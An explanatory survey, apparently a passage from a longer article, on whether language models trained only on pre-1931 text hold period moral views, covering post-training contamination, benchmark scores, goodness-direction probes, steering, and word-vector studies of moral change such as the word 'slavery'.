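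Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. These examples were not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so they had talkie write answers to new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge them, and trained talkie to make the preferred answers more likely. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and another Claude model.

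The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, but training on its preferences can change other things too. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists of web journalism. If one answer says that a wife should obey her husband and another says that the couple should decide together, a modern judge may well rate the second as more helpful. After thousands of such choices, the model's stated views could shift without anyone intending it. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern AI shapes talkie anachronistically, and they hope to use period-restricted models as judges in future.

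Luo and colleagues instead restricted the words in the replies. Every reply in their examples comes from a passage written before 1913 and may use only words found in that passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A program throws out any reply that breaks this rule. They made 1,000 examples this way, with Claude Opus writing questions to fit the replies and people checking them. They then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write such questions, which gave them 287,860 more question-and-reply pairs.

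This keeps out "teenager" and "television", but not every modern opinion. For example, "A woman may refuse her husband" uses only words already in use by 1913. A modern model also selected which pairs to keep, so its preferences could still influence what the examples say. The method is still much stricter than the one in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which takes modern examples and keeps those that a small modern model classes as "timeless". That filter is designed to catch facts that could go out of date, which don't usually include moral opinions.

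The remedy reduces quality only slightly. In a comparison of answers to 376 prompts, the better chat version of TypewriterLM won 46.5 percent of the time against GPT-1900, whose examples came from modern models writing freely.

The goodness test can avoid most of this problem because a probe uses the model's activations and doesn't require the model to answer questions. Researchers can fit the probe to a base model, and base versions of both talkie and TypewriterLM are available. Post-training can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to modern values. TypewriterLM's surprisal on events from its own period rose from 1.24 to 1.96 bits per byte after training on the smaller set of examples.

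Researchers can already experiment on talkie's activations. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked talkie "Who are you?" while turning single neurons up or down. Each of talkie's 40 layers has 13,696 neurons, which are units that contribute to the activation at that layer. The answers ranged from an Egyptian sin-cleanser to Rebellion personified. The answers are not evidence about morality, but a researcher with the same access could look for a goodness direction.

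### The modern twin

If a goodness direction in talkie gives a low score to a marriage between a black woman and a white man, the cause might be its training text, which dates from before 1931. But the low score could also come from a poor probe, a badly worded sentence, or the fact that talkie is weaker than current models.

Levine and colleagues trained a second model that helps separate these explanations. It has the same design as talkie and used the same amount of computation, but it was trained on FineWeb, a large collection of present-day web pages. This modern twin is available for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, the project's Hugging Face page. A researcher can fit the same probe to both models with the same contrast pairs. If the marriage scores low in talkie but gets an ordinary score in the twin, the difference probably comes from the training text rather than the wording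 of the sentence.

Besides being older, Talkie's training text comes from books and newspapers and is full of transcription errors, while the twin's comes from clean web pages, many of them informal. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard knowledge tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and the different range of subjects account for some of the rest. The two models are closer on basic language and number tasks, which is encouraging for a test that uses short, simple sentences.

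Liu's small models are better matched because they all learned from Chinese text prepared in the same way. Among comparable English sets, the five versions of Ranke-4B share a design and differ in their cutoff dates, but even the latest stops in 1946, so none can serve as a modern counterpart. Liu also cites small models that Fittschen and colleagues trained on English text from five periods.

### How capable the models are

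The model must at least track who did what to whom. If it cannot distinguish a sentence about a man selling a horse from one about a man selling his servant's child, its score for either sentence is useless.

Luo and colleagues tested several models on two common benchmarks. HellaSwag describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four ways to continue it, only one of which makes sense. ARC has multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, in an easy set and a harder one. A model that guessed at random would score about 25 percent on each.

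| Model | ARC, easy | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, 2019) | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern, 2025) | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie performs about as well as GPT-2 XL on everyday scenes, though it has more than eight times as many parameters. TimeCapsuleLLM does barely better than guessing and is probably too weak for the moral test.

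Some of the gap comes from the language of the questions. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite 2,048 HellaSwag scenes in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. The wording of the contrast pairs could affect a probe in the same way. A fair comparison between talkie and its twin would need each pair in both old and modern prose.

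*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model represents the writing of a period, which is closer to what the moral test needs. Its 866 questions and their answers come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works printed in Bombay and Tokyo. Each question comes with a context. For one question, about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, the correct answer is the one an Indian nationalist historian gave in 1922. The wrong answers include one from a colonial government report.

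Talkie did best when Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the real answer and the wrong ones. On questions that involve filling in missing words or sentences, talkie's base model ranked the real answer above the wrong ones 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the twin. On questions that require a whole passage in a given voice, the figures were 24.9 and 13.6 percent. The twin often ranked a wrong answer higher because it was in modern prose, so style explains part of talkie's lead.

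When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 6.3 on the missing-text questions, against 93.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 32.9 against 71.4 on the questions that ask for a passage. Underwood and colleagues think a good written answer shows that a model can produce one suitable reply, perhaps after long reasoning, while the probabilities show whether a model reflects what people of the period were likely to write. The probabilities are more relevant to a goodness direction, which depends on patterns in the training text. However, Underwood and colleagues don't think any model yet scores high enough on that measure to support firm conclusions about the past.

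### Why a modern model cannot stand in

GPT-6 Astra's scores raise the question of why researchers should use a weak model trained on bad scans. A modern model can write in the style of 1900 when asked, and it would be much easier to use.

In their 2025 test of imitation, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 to continue, and trained a separate program to estimate when each continuation was written. They compared these estimates with those for real passages, using a measure that is 0 when two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, and its continuations were in the style of the period but often rambled.

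Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new text. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period, a smaller version of GPT-4o scored 0.002 on the same measure. For a test with expert readers, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again, this time on about 200 answers from old books. They showed the readers four replies to each question, one of them from a real book. The readers picked the real one 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's reply 30 percent of the time, and a reply from one of the two models without fine-tuning the remaining 14 percent.

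The experts also found it hard to judge a single passage on its own. They had to ask themselves, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone checking whether a modern model had adopted the moral outlook of 1914 would face the same difficulty, and would need to know the period's views already.

Modern models have since become much better at style. In the *Chronologic* experiments, passages by GPT-6 usually read as if written within four years of the target date. But Underwood and colleagues also found that such models exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past. They can make female characters implausibly pious, for example. A model that does this might condemn a working wife more harshly than most writers of 1900 did.

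Better imitation would not solve the problem for a probe. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed, and argues that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight. TimeCapsuleLLM gives the same reason for not fine-tuning GPT-2, which would keep what it had already learned. It argues that a model trained from scratch on old text would not have to pretend to be old.

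Fine-tuning on 200 passages cost Underwood and colleagues only $29.50, but it doesn't solve this problem. If a probe of such a model matched the later view, the direction might represent harm, or the probe might be detecting modern approval that the model retained despite writing in period prose.

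## How a goodness direction is found, and what it tracks in present-day models

To fit a probe to talkie or TypewriterLM, a researcher has to turn each example text into a single activation. The model computes an activation at every token, and researchers usually take the one at the last token because by then the model has processed the whole text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* instead averages over all the tokens. Researchers also have to pick a layer, and good and bad texts tend to be easiest to separate near the middle of the model.

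Once there is a direction, scoring a new text is simple. If *h* is the text's activation and *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, then

score = *v* · *h* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ

The harder part is choosing *v*.

### Four ways to choose the direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, were the first to report a moral direction in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, and named the result the MoralDirection. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and computed a list of numbers for each action. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out:

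*m* = the direction of length 1 that makes Σ (*m* · (*u*ᵢ − *ū*))² as large as possible

Here *u*ᵢ is the list for one action and *ū* is the average of all the lists. The score of a new phrase *u* is *u* · *m*, rescaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

The MoralDirection accounted for only 25.64 percent of the variation among the actions. In an older sentence encoder, the leading direction accounted for 12.11 percent.

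Principal component analysis uses no labels, but its result still depends on the researcher's judgement about which actions to include. Schramowski and colleagues chose actions that earlier work had found to be positive, neutral or negative, so moral quality was likely to be the largest difference among them.

A simpler method subtracts one average from another:

*v* = (average activation of the good texts) − (average activation of the bad texts)

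*Value Entanglement* used this method on chat models, with 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. One good sentence is about smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and one bad sentence is about setting off a nuclear device in an ocean trench to cause a tsunami. These sentences differ in much more than moral quality, so the direction could partly reflect advanced technology or the size of a disaster. As a check, the paper scored 464 other moral scenarios, and the scores correlated with people's ratings.

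A researcher can also train a probe on labelled examples. The usual kind is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

*p*(good) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*v* · *h* + *b*))

Training adjusts *v* and the number *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, found that this method worked better than subtracting averages in all twelve models they tried. Their best probe correctly classified 82.3 percent of short first-person moral scenarios, compared with about 52 percent for always giving the more common answer.

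A probe can learn almost any division of its training texts, even a random one, when each text's activations contain far more numbers than there are texts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained each probe on 64 texts, with 2,048 numbers for each text, so only the probe's accuracy on new texts is informative.

Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They were looking for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but a researcher could try the same approach on moral statements. Each text appears twice, for example once ending "This was right" and once ending "This was wrong". A probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋, and training makes the following quantity small:

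loss = (*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25.

This looks attractive for a historical test because nobody alive today has to label anything. However, any property that flips between the two versions will satisfy the formula, including whether most writers of the period would have agreed with the statement, which the researcher needs to distinguish from goodness. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction is "right", so somebody has to decide that afterwards.

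### A worked example

Take again a model whose activations contain only two numbers, and suppose that four texts have these activations:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| He returned the purse | (3, 0) |
| He rescued the drowning sailor | (3, 8) |
| He stole the purse | (1, 0) |
| He robbed the shipwrecked sailor | (1, 8) |

The first number is higher for stories about good acts, and the second is higher for stories about the sea. The good texts average (3, 4) and the bad ones (1, 4). Subtracting the bad average from the good one gives (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to a length of 1. Because the second number is 0, whether a story is about the sea doesn't affect its score along this direction.

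Principal component analysis gives a different answer. The points lie 1 unit from their centre in the first number and 4 units in the second, so the variances are 1 and 16. The leading component is (0, 1), which accounts for 16/17, or 94 percent, of the variation and contains no moral information. The method works only if moral quality is the largest difference among the examples.

Subtracting averages can fail too. Suppose the researcher replaces the returned purse with a second sea rescue, also at (3, 8). The good texts now average (3, 8), the bad ones still average (1, 4), and the difference is (2, 4). Because this direction mostly measures whether a text is about the sea, robbing the shipwrecked sailor scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 8 = 34, while returning the purse scores only 2 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 6.

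A trained probe does better on this set. It has to separate the rescued sailor at (3, 8) from the robbed one at (1, 8), and those points differ only in the first number, so with enough training its direction turns towards (1, 0). This works only because the set contains a bad act at sea. If every good text were about the sea and every bad one about land, no method could separate the two properties. Contrast pairs are meant to prevent this, and choosing them for old text is a separate task.

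### How much the choice of method matters

In real models, the methods give related but different directions. Researchers compare two directions with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between trained probes and differences of averages for the same moral category. These correspond to angles of about 45 degrees, so the two methods could easily disagree about a borderline text. The paper also reports that principal component analysis of the differences within each pair of sentences did poorly, with the leading component accounting for only 8 to 11 percent of the variation.

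The choice of examples mattered even more. When the paper fitted directions to a separate set of sentences written by psychologists, their cosines with its own directions for the same categories were only 0.07 to 0.21. Some of the gap is probably noise, because the psychologists' set had only five sentences per category. Still, a result about slavery that depended on one set of examples would be weak, so a researcher would need to replicate it with examples written by someone else.

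### Grammar, prices and emotional tone

*Value Entanglement* tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar, using 17 acts, each written in four versions with more and more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In one of OpenAI's embedding models, the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, although each correlated at only 0.04 with physical movement, an unrelated property.

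Scores along the embedding model's moral direction correlated strongly with people's moral ratings (0.82) and had almost no correlation with their grammar ratings (0.01). Scores along the grammatical direction also correlated much more with the moral ratings (0.68) than with the grammar ratings (0.14).

The same thing happened in the answers of some chat models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B rated sentences for grammar from −10 to 10. It gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages, despite the mistake. A correlation of 0.40 remained among sentences matched for how well the model predicted them, so the link is not fully explained by wrongdoing and bad grammar both being fairly rare in text.

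This is partly reassuring for a test on old text. Talkie learned from pages full of transcription errors, so a goodness direction that scored misspelled text as morally bad would be useless. The moral direction seems fairly resistant to that problem, at least in modern models. But the grammatical direction in Qwen2.5 7B also tracked morality, even though it had passed its own check of separating correct sentences from incorrect ones. A goodness direction could likewise separate rescues from robberies perfectly and still be tracking something else.

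Emotional tone is the most worrying candidate for what a goodness direction might track instead of goodness. The six probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* each separated sentences about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, so they had something in common. To check whether any six probes would overlap this much, the paper built six more in the same way for non-moral properties such as verb tense, topic and formality. Their average cosine was only 0.013.

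So the moral probes share something that probes in general do not. But sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also more emotional than neutral sentences, so the shared part might be emotion. One of the non-moral probes was for sentiment, but a single probe cannot show whether several kinds of emotional text would share a direction. The paper describes a control that could show this, but reports that it was not run. The control is a set of probes comparing neutral sentences with emotional but non-moral ones, such as a sentence about a child dying of fever, where nobody has done anything wrong.

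The same doubt applies to a goodness direction, even though it separates good from bad and these probes separate moral text from neutral text. A direction fitted to rescues and murders might instead represent pleasant and unpleasant feeling. Slaveholders often recorded the purchase of a person in the same flat language as the purchase of a horse. If the direction tracked tone, such a record would score as harmless, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction reflected the period's approval of slavery. Describing acceptable and unacceptable acts in equally flat language would help to rule out tone as the explanation.

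Style causes another problem, which is easier to fix. The paper trained its probes on plain statements, then tested them on short stories about moral dilemmas. The moral text still scored above its neutral partner more than 90 percent of the time, but the dividing line between "moral" and "neutral" had shifted, and some probes did little better than chance when they used the old line. A score for a slave auction therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other acts described in the same style.

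### Whose norms the direction follows

Ramezani and Xu's experiment is the closest modern parallel to the test on old text, because it applies a direction based on one culture's moral judgements to other cultures' customs. They fitted their ethics direction mainly to scenarios that people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled. Then they used 1,818 short descriptions of behaviour from 75 countries, mostly about manners. One describes a visitor presenting flowers with both hands, which is correct in Lebanon. The descriptions do not name the country. The model has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, and the researchers measure how closely its activation lines up with the ethics direction.

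Most models were more likely to reject an acceptable behaviour the less closely it aligned with the ethics direction. In the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the correlation between alignment with the direction and rejection was −0.545. On average, customs from North America and from Europe and Central Asia aligned most closely, while those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa aligned least. Customs from rich countries aligned more closely than those from poor ones.

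Scores were higher for customs from the countries that probably supplied most of the training text, which is some evidence that the direction represents approval. Presenting flowers with both hands harms nobody, so a direction that represented harm or consent should give acceptable manners about the same score wherever they come from.

Unfamiliar customs may instead score low simply because they are rare in the training text, and Ramezani and Xu suggest comparing common and rare customs to test this. They also acknowledge that they fitted their direction to labels from English speakers, and propose fitting others to the judgements of other cultures. The pattern was weak or absent in three of the four Gemma 2 models from Google.

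Post-training strengthened the pattern in several models. In Mistral 7B, the correlation was −0.498 in the base version and −0.696 in the chat version. Using base models avoids this effect, but their results show that ordinary training text can produce much of the pattern by itself.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, compared two languages inside one model, Meta's Llama 3.1. They used pairs of sentences with the same opening. At an animal shelter, for example, the speaker either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. They took the moral vocabulary from an English dictionary of moral terms and from a Chinese one designed to include ideas such as filial piety. For each of five moral concerns, they trained separate probes for virtue and vice in each language, and tested every probe on the other language. They summarised the result as a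 difference:

δ = (accuracy of the English probe on Chinese) − (accuracy of the Chinese probe on English)

For care, δ was about −0.28, because the Chinese probes worked well on English sentences while the English ones did badly on Chinese. Betrayal was similar. The pattern was reversed for purity (0.30) and respect for authority (0.22). Probes for degradation, such as defiling something sacred, worked well both ways, while those for cheating, loyalty and disobedience worked badly both ways.

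Hu and colleagues explain the result for care with the Confucian idea of *ren*, which includes duties of benevolence as well as avoiding harm. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation. Some of the differences could also come from how Gemini 3 Pro writes in each language, because this language model wrote all the sentences and nobody checked them on a large scale.

The results fit neither explanation of the goodness direction very well. The Chinese care probes worked better on English than we would expect if moral directions represented only local approval, and the English probes worked worse on Chinese than we would expect if those directions represented harm itself. Llama 3.1 was also trained on both languages at once, including, presumably, many translations. A model trained only on old English text has no such exposure to the views of a later period, so there is less reason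 to expect its goodness direction to match them.

### Reading a direction and using it

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use that information to predict the next word. Similarly, a stranger might guess a letter writer's age from the handwriting, though the age doesn't affect what the letter means.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. This is called steering:

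*h*′ = *h* + *α**v*

The number *α* sets the size of the push, and a negative *α* reverses it. In the worked example, adding 2 × (1, 0) to the stolen purse at (1, 0) moves it to (3, 0), where the returned purse is. If the model uses the direction, it should then continue the story as if the man had given the purse back.

Hu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 with directions made by subtracting the average for vice from the average for virtue. They gave it the opening of a story about an injured bird that had fallen from a tree. Without steering, Llama wrote that this was a sign something was wrong. When steered towards care, it wrote that a little girl gently picked up the bird to help. Across many such openings, GPT-5 judged more than 85 percent of the continuations virtuous after a strong push towards virtue, and less than 20 percent after an equally strong push towards vice.

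*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested steering more widely, on 14 models and five moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 model-and-concern pairs, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Half of the models were base models, so the method does not depend on post-training.

Researchers can also remove or reverse a direction. Subtracting (*v* · *h*)*v* from an activation sets its score along *v* to zero, and subtracting twice that reverses the score. *Value Entanglement* reversed the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B while the model rated sentences. As expected, the model's moral ratings got worse, and their correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings improved, and so did its estimates of objects' prices, whose correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So the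 model had been using the direction, even in tasks where it made the ratings less accurate. But a correlation of 0.68 is still high, so much of the model's information about morality must have been stored elsewhere.

Steering experiments also need controls, because a strong enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. Researchers should compare the result with pushes of equal size in random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports some steering effects but treats them as preliminary, because the study lacked this comparison and its largest effects came from unusually strong pushes.

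When Ramezani and Xu added their ethics direction to the chat version of Llama 2, the model accepted more of the customs that are acceptable, and its overall performance improved. But it also accepted more of the behaviour that is not acceptable, so the direction may work partly by pushing the model towards answering "yes".

Even well-controlled steering could not show whether a direction represents goodness or approval. Writers in most periods admired kindness and honesty, so steering a model towards what the writers of its training text admired would also make its characters kinder and more honest. Steering can show that a model uses the direction, which makes the direction's score for a reversed case more informative.

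### What to expect from a model trained on old text

Talkie probably has a usable goodness direction. All seven base models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* had directions for all five moral concerns. Such directions also form early in training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* followed the training of OLMo 2, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model several times smaller than Talkie. Probes went from chance to 97 percent accuracy in the first 5,000 of the 36,000 training steps examined.

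The direction may be weaker and less consistent than the best figures suggest. When *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applied directions fitted to short invented scenarios to real Reddit posts, some barely separated the posts. Base models can also have directions that point the wrong way at some layers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, posts about a moral concern scored below the baseline for ordinary social conventions in 33 percent of layers, compared with 4 percent after post-training. A researcher who picked such a layer could report that slavery scored as good without realizing that the direction was backwards. Scoring an uncontested wrong, such as poisoning a well, at the same layer would reveal the mistake.

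There is less evidence about which view the direction would match. Ramezani and Xu's results suggest that a direction favours the customs of the people who wrote most of the text, and Schramowski and colleagues described their direction as reflecting the norms of whoever produced BERT's training data. On this evidence, the direction in a period-restricted model would more likely match its period's consensus than the later view. But much of the evidence concerns manners, and people across cultures may well agree more about cruelty than about manners.

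The score may also depend on which details the sentence mentions. Eighteenth-century writers who accepted slavery still condemned beating a helpless person or taking a child from its mother in other settings, and a model could learn this from them. A sentence about a man buying a family at auction might then score close to ordinary trade, while one about him selling the youngest child away from her mother might score close to cruelty. If so, the model's scores would seem to match its period's view on the first sentence and the later view on the second.

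## Moral change measured in dated word vectors

Researchers used word vectors to measure moral change in old text before anyone trained a large language model on it. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a single word. It is the same wherever the word appears, whereas a language model's activation for a word such as "slavery" depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers learn a separate set of vectors from each decade's books and check whether a word has moved closer to words for virtue or words for vice.

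### Learning the vectors and lining up the decades

A program learns word vectors by filling in blanks. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example "please put the ____ on the table", in which the program must predict "knife" from the words around it. Every word starts with a random vector. After each guess, the program shifts the vectors slightly to make the right word more probable. Words that fit the same blanks, such as "knife" and "fork", end up with similar vectors.

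Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, did this separately for each decade of Google Books from 1800 to 1999, a collection of 850 billion words. Because each set starts from random numbers, two decades can have the same arrangement of words turned to face different ways. Suppose "theft" is at (1, 0) and "charity" at (0, 1) in the 1850s, and they are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the 1860s. The two words are as far apart as before, but all their numbers have changed. The remedy is to rotate one decade onto the next:

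*R* = the rotation *Q* that makes ‖*QW*₁ − *W*₂‖ as small as possible

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ contain all the word vectors from the two decades. In the example, *R* is a quarter turn, which makes the vectors for both words match exactly. If the vector for "slavery" still differs after the rotation, people have probably begun to use the word differently.

Hamilton and colleagues checked the method on 28 changes that dictionaries and earlier studies had already documented, such as "awful" moving from "full of awe" to "terrible". Their best version got the direction of all 28 right on Google Books. The method was less reliable at finding changes by itself. Of the ten words that moved furthest in fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven had changed meaning. "Romance" was among the ten only because some scanned covers carried advertisements.

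*Time-Out* (2019) proposes avoiding the rotation by learning all the periods together and giving separate dated vectors only to the words under study. The moral scores for single words described below don't depend on the rotation, because each score compares a word with other words from its own decade, and rotating all of that decade's vectors together leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged.

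### Slavery and democracy from 1800 to 1999

In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019) used Hamilton's vectors to track changes in moral views over two centuries. They took their examples of moral words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which sorts words into five virtues, such as care and fairness, and five matching vices, such as harm and cheating. They scored each word at three levels: whether it is closer to the moral words or to a set of emotionally neutral ones (relevance), whether it is closer to virtue or vice (polarity), and which of the ten categories it is closest to.

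At every level they averaged the vectors of each group of example words and measured how far the new word was from each average:

*p*(group) ∝ e^−(distance from the word to the group's average)

If "slavery" lies 1.2 from the virtue average and 1.0 from the vice average, the two weights are 0.30 and 0.37, and the probability of virtue is 0.30 ÷ 0.67, or 45 percent. The dividing line falls halfway between the two averages, so the method closely resembles finding a goodness direction by subtracting one average from the other, except that it works on words instead of whole texts.

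To test the method, Xie and colleagues left out one example word at a time and classified it from the rest. With the 1990s vectors, they got the polarity right for 90 percent of words and the category right for 59 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing the category. Polarity accuracy averaged 89 percent over all twenty decades, so the words for virtue and vice form separate groups in old books too.

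"Slavery" starts on the border between virtue and vice in the first decade of the nineteenth century and moves towards the centre of vice over the next 200 years, with a drop around the 1860s. "Democracy" moves the other way. Xie and colleagues describe it as morally negative in the early 1800s, when it was associated with subversion, and as positive today because it is associated with fairness. However, their table of the fastest-changing nouns lists the earliest category for "democracy" as authority, a virtue.

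That table comes from a search through 10,000 common nouns. These are some of the words whose polarity changed fastest, with the decade in which their category switched:

| Word | Change in polarity | Early category | Modern category | Decade of switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | Up | Subversion | Fairness | 1810s |
| Help | Up | Sanctity | Care | 1880s |
| Democracy | Up | Authority | Fairness | 1800s |
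| Propaganda | Down | Authority | Subversion | 1910s |
| Humiliation | Down | Authority | Harm | 1800s |

The early categories look unreliable. Eight of the ten words that fell fastest started in the authority category, including "cheerfulness" and "exertion", which have little to do with authority. "Propaganda" also changed its meaning. It once referred mainly to the Catholic Church's organisation for missions, so its fall is only partly a change in what people thought of the same thing.

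The drop for "slavery" coincides with the American Civil War. It comes about thirty years after Parliament voted for abolition and more than seventy after the British campaign began, so the score lagged well behind organised opinion in Britain. It is harder to tell whether it also lagged American opinion, because there were no opinion polls and the collection mixes British and American books. The series also starts too late to show how the word scored before the campaign. By 1800 abolitionists had been publishing for decades, and their books may be why "slavery" starts on the border instead of among the virtues.

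Xie and colleagues compared their scores with public opinion only once, using a survey from 2013 in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, such as abortion. Topics that more people found acceptable tended to have more positive vectors in the 1990s. This test compares different topics at about the same time, so it can't show whether vectors change before or after public opinion does.

For the goodness test, the curve for "slavery" is mild evidence that a moral measure learned from old books follows the opinions in those books. If the measure tracked harm, "slavery" should have scored strongly as vice from the start.

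### The Moral Choice Machine

A single vector for the word "killing" cannot distinguish killing time from killing people. In 2019, Jentzsch and colleagues introduced a method that scores whole phrases. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) extended it to books and news from 1510 to 2009. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) applied the same approach to BERT, the model in which the group later found its MoralDirection.

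The method uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into 512 numbers. It puts an action into ten questions, such as "Should I kill people?", and compares each question with a yes and a no:

score = cos(question, "Yes, you should") − cos(question, "No, you should not")

An action's score is the average over the ten questions. With the original encoder, killing time scored 0.009 and killing people scored −0.047. But eating animal products scored −0.061, worse than killing people, and torturing prisoners scored 0.003. Adding pleasant words can also raise the score. "Harm people" scored −0.058, while "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019.

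Schramowski and colleagues then trained the encoder further on digitised British Library books and Reuters news. For each period, they ranked well over a hundred actions, with 1 being the most acceptable.

| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 1996–1997 | News 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 123 | 84 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 125 |
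| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94 | 19 | 27 |
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Trust a machine | 97 | 121 | 13 | 73 | 86 | 56 |

Some of these ranks are clearly wrong historically. Going to church comes near the bottom for 1510 to 1699, although for much of that time English law fined people who stayed away. Divorce ranks high in eighteenth-century books, and "divorce a rich wife" is rated the most acceptable action, although an Englishman then usually needed an Act of Parliament to divorce and marry again.

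One likely cause is that the encoder had already learned from web forums, news pages and Wikipedia before it read any old books. Fine-tuning a modern model on period prose has the same problem. The books from before 1700 never mention trusting a machine, yet the action still received a rank for that period. There are also only 1.4 million sentences from before 1700, compared with 231 million from the nineteenth century.

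We can learn little about timing from the experiment. A single score for all of 1700 to 1799 can't show whether moral views changed before or after a campaign that began in the 1780s, and the published rankings include neither slavery nor votes for women. The news results are more believable. Between 1987 and 2009, going to work and going to school rose in the ranking, while becoming a good parent fell from third to ninth. But Schramowski and colleagues did not compare these changes with opinion polls, and a news agency that covers business may simply have written more about work.

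### Growing concern for people, animals and the environment

Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, asked a broader question. Instead of following one practice, they tested whether English books had come to express more concern for others in general. They chose 84 words, with fourteen each for family, ingroups, outgroups, marginalised people, animals and the environment. Using Hamilton's vectors again, they scored each word from the 1830s to the 1990s:

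score = (average cosine with words for concern) − (average cosine with words for indifference)

The words for concern include "care", "sympathy" and "help", and those for indifference include "apathy" and "neglect". The scores rose over time, with a slope of 0.12 on a standardised scale. They rose more for terms for marginalised people, such as "pauper" and "disabled", than for terms for family and ingroups. By the end of the period, scores for marginalised people were indistinguishable from those for ingroups.

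The trend remained when Leach and colleagues controlled for how positive the language around each word had become and for how often the word appeared. They also found similar slopes in fiction and in a smaller, balanced collection of American writing. But they call the trends modest, and the gaps between groups are much larger. For example, family words averaged 1.48 and outgroup words −0.49.

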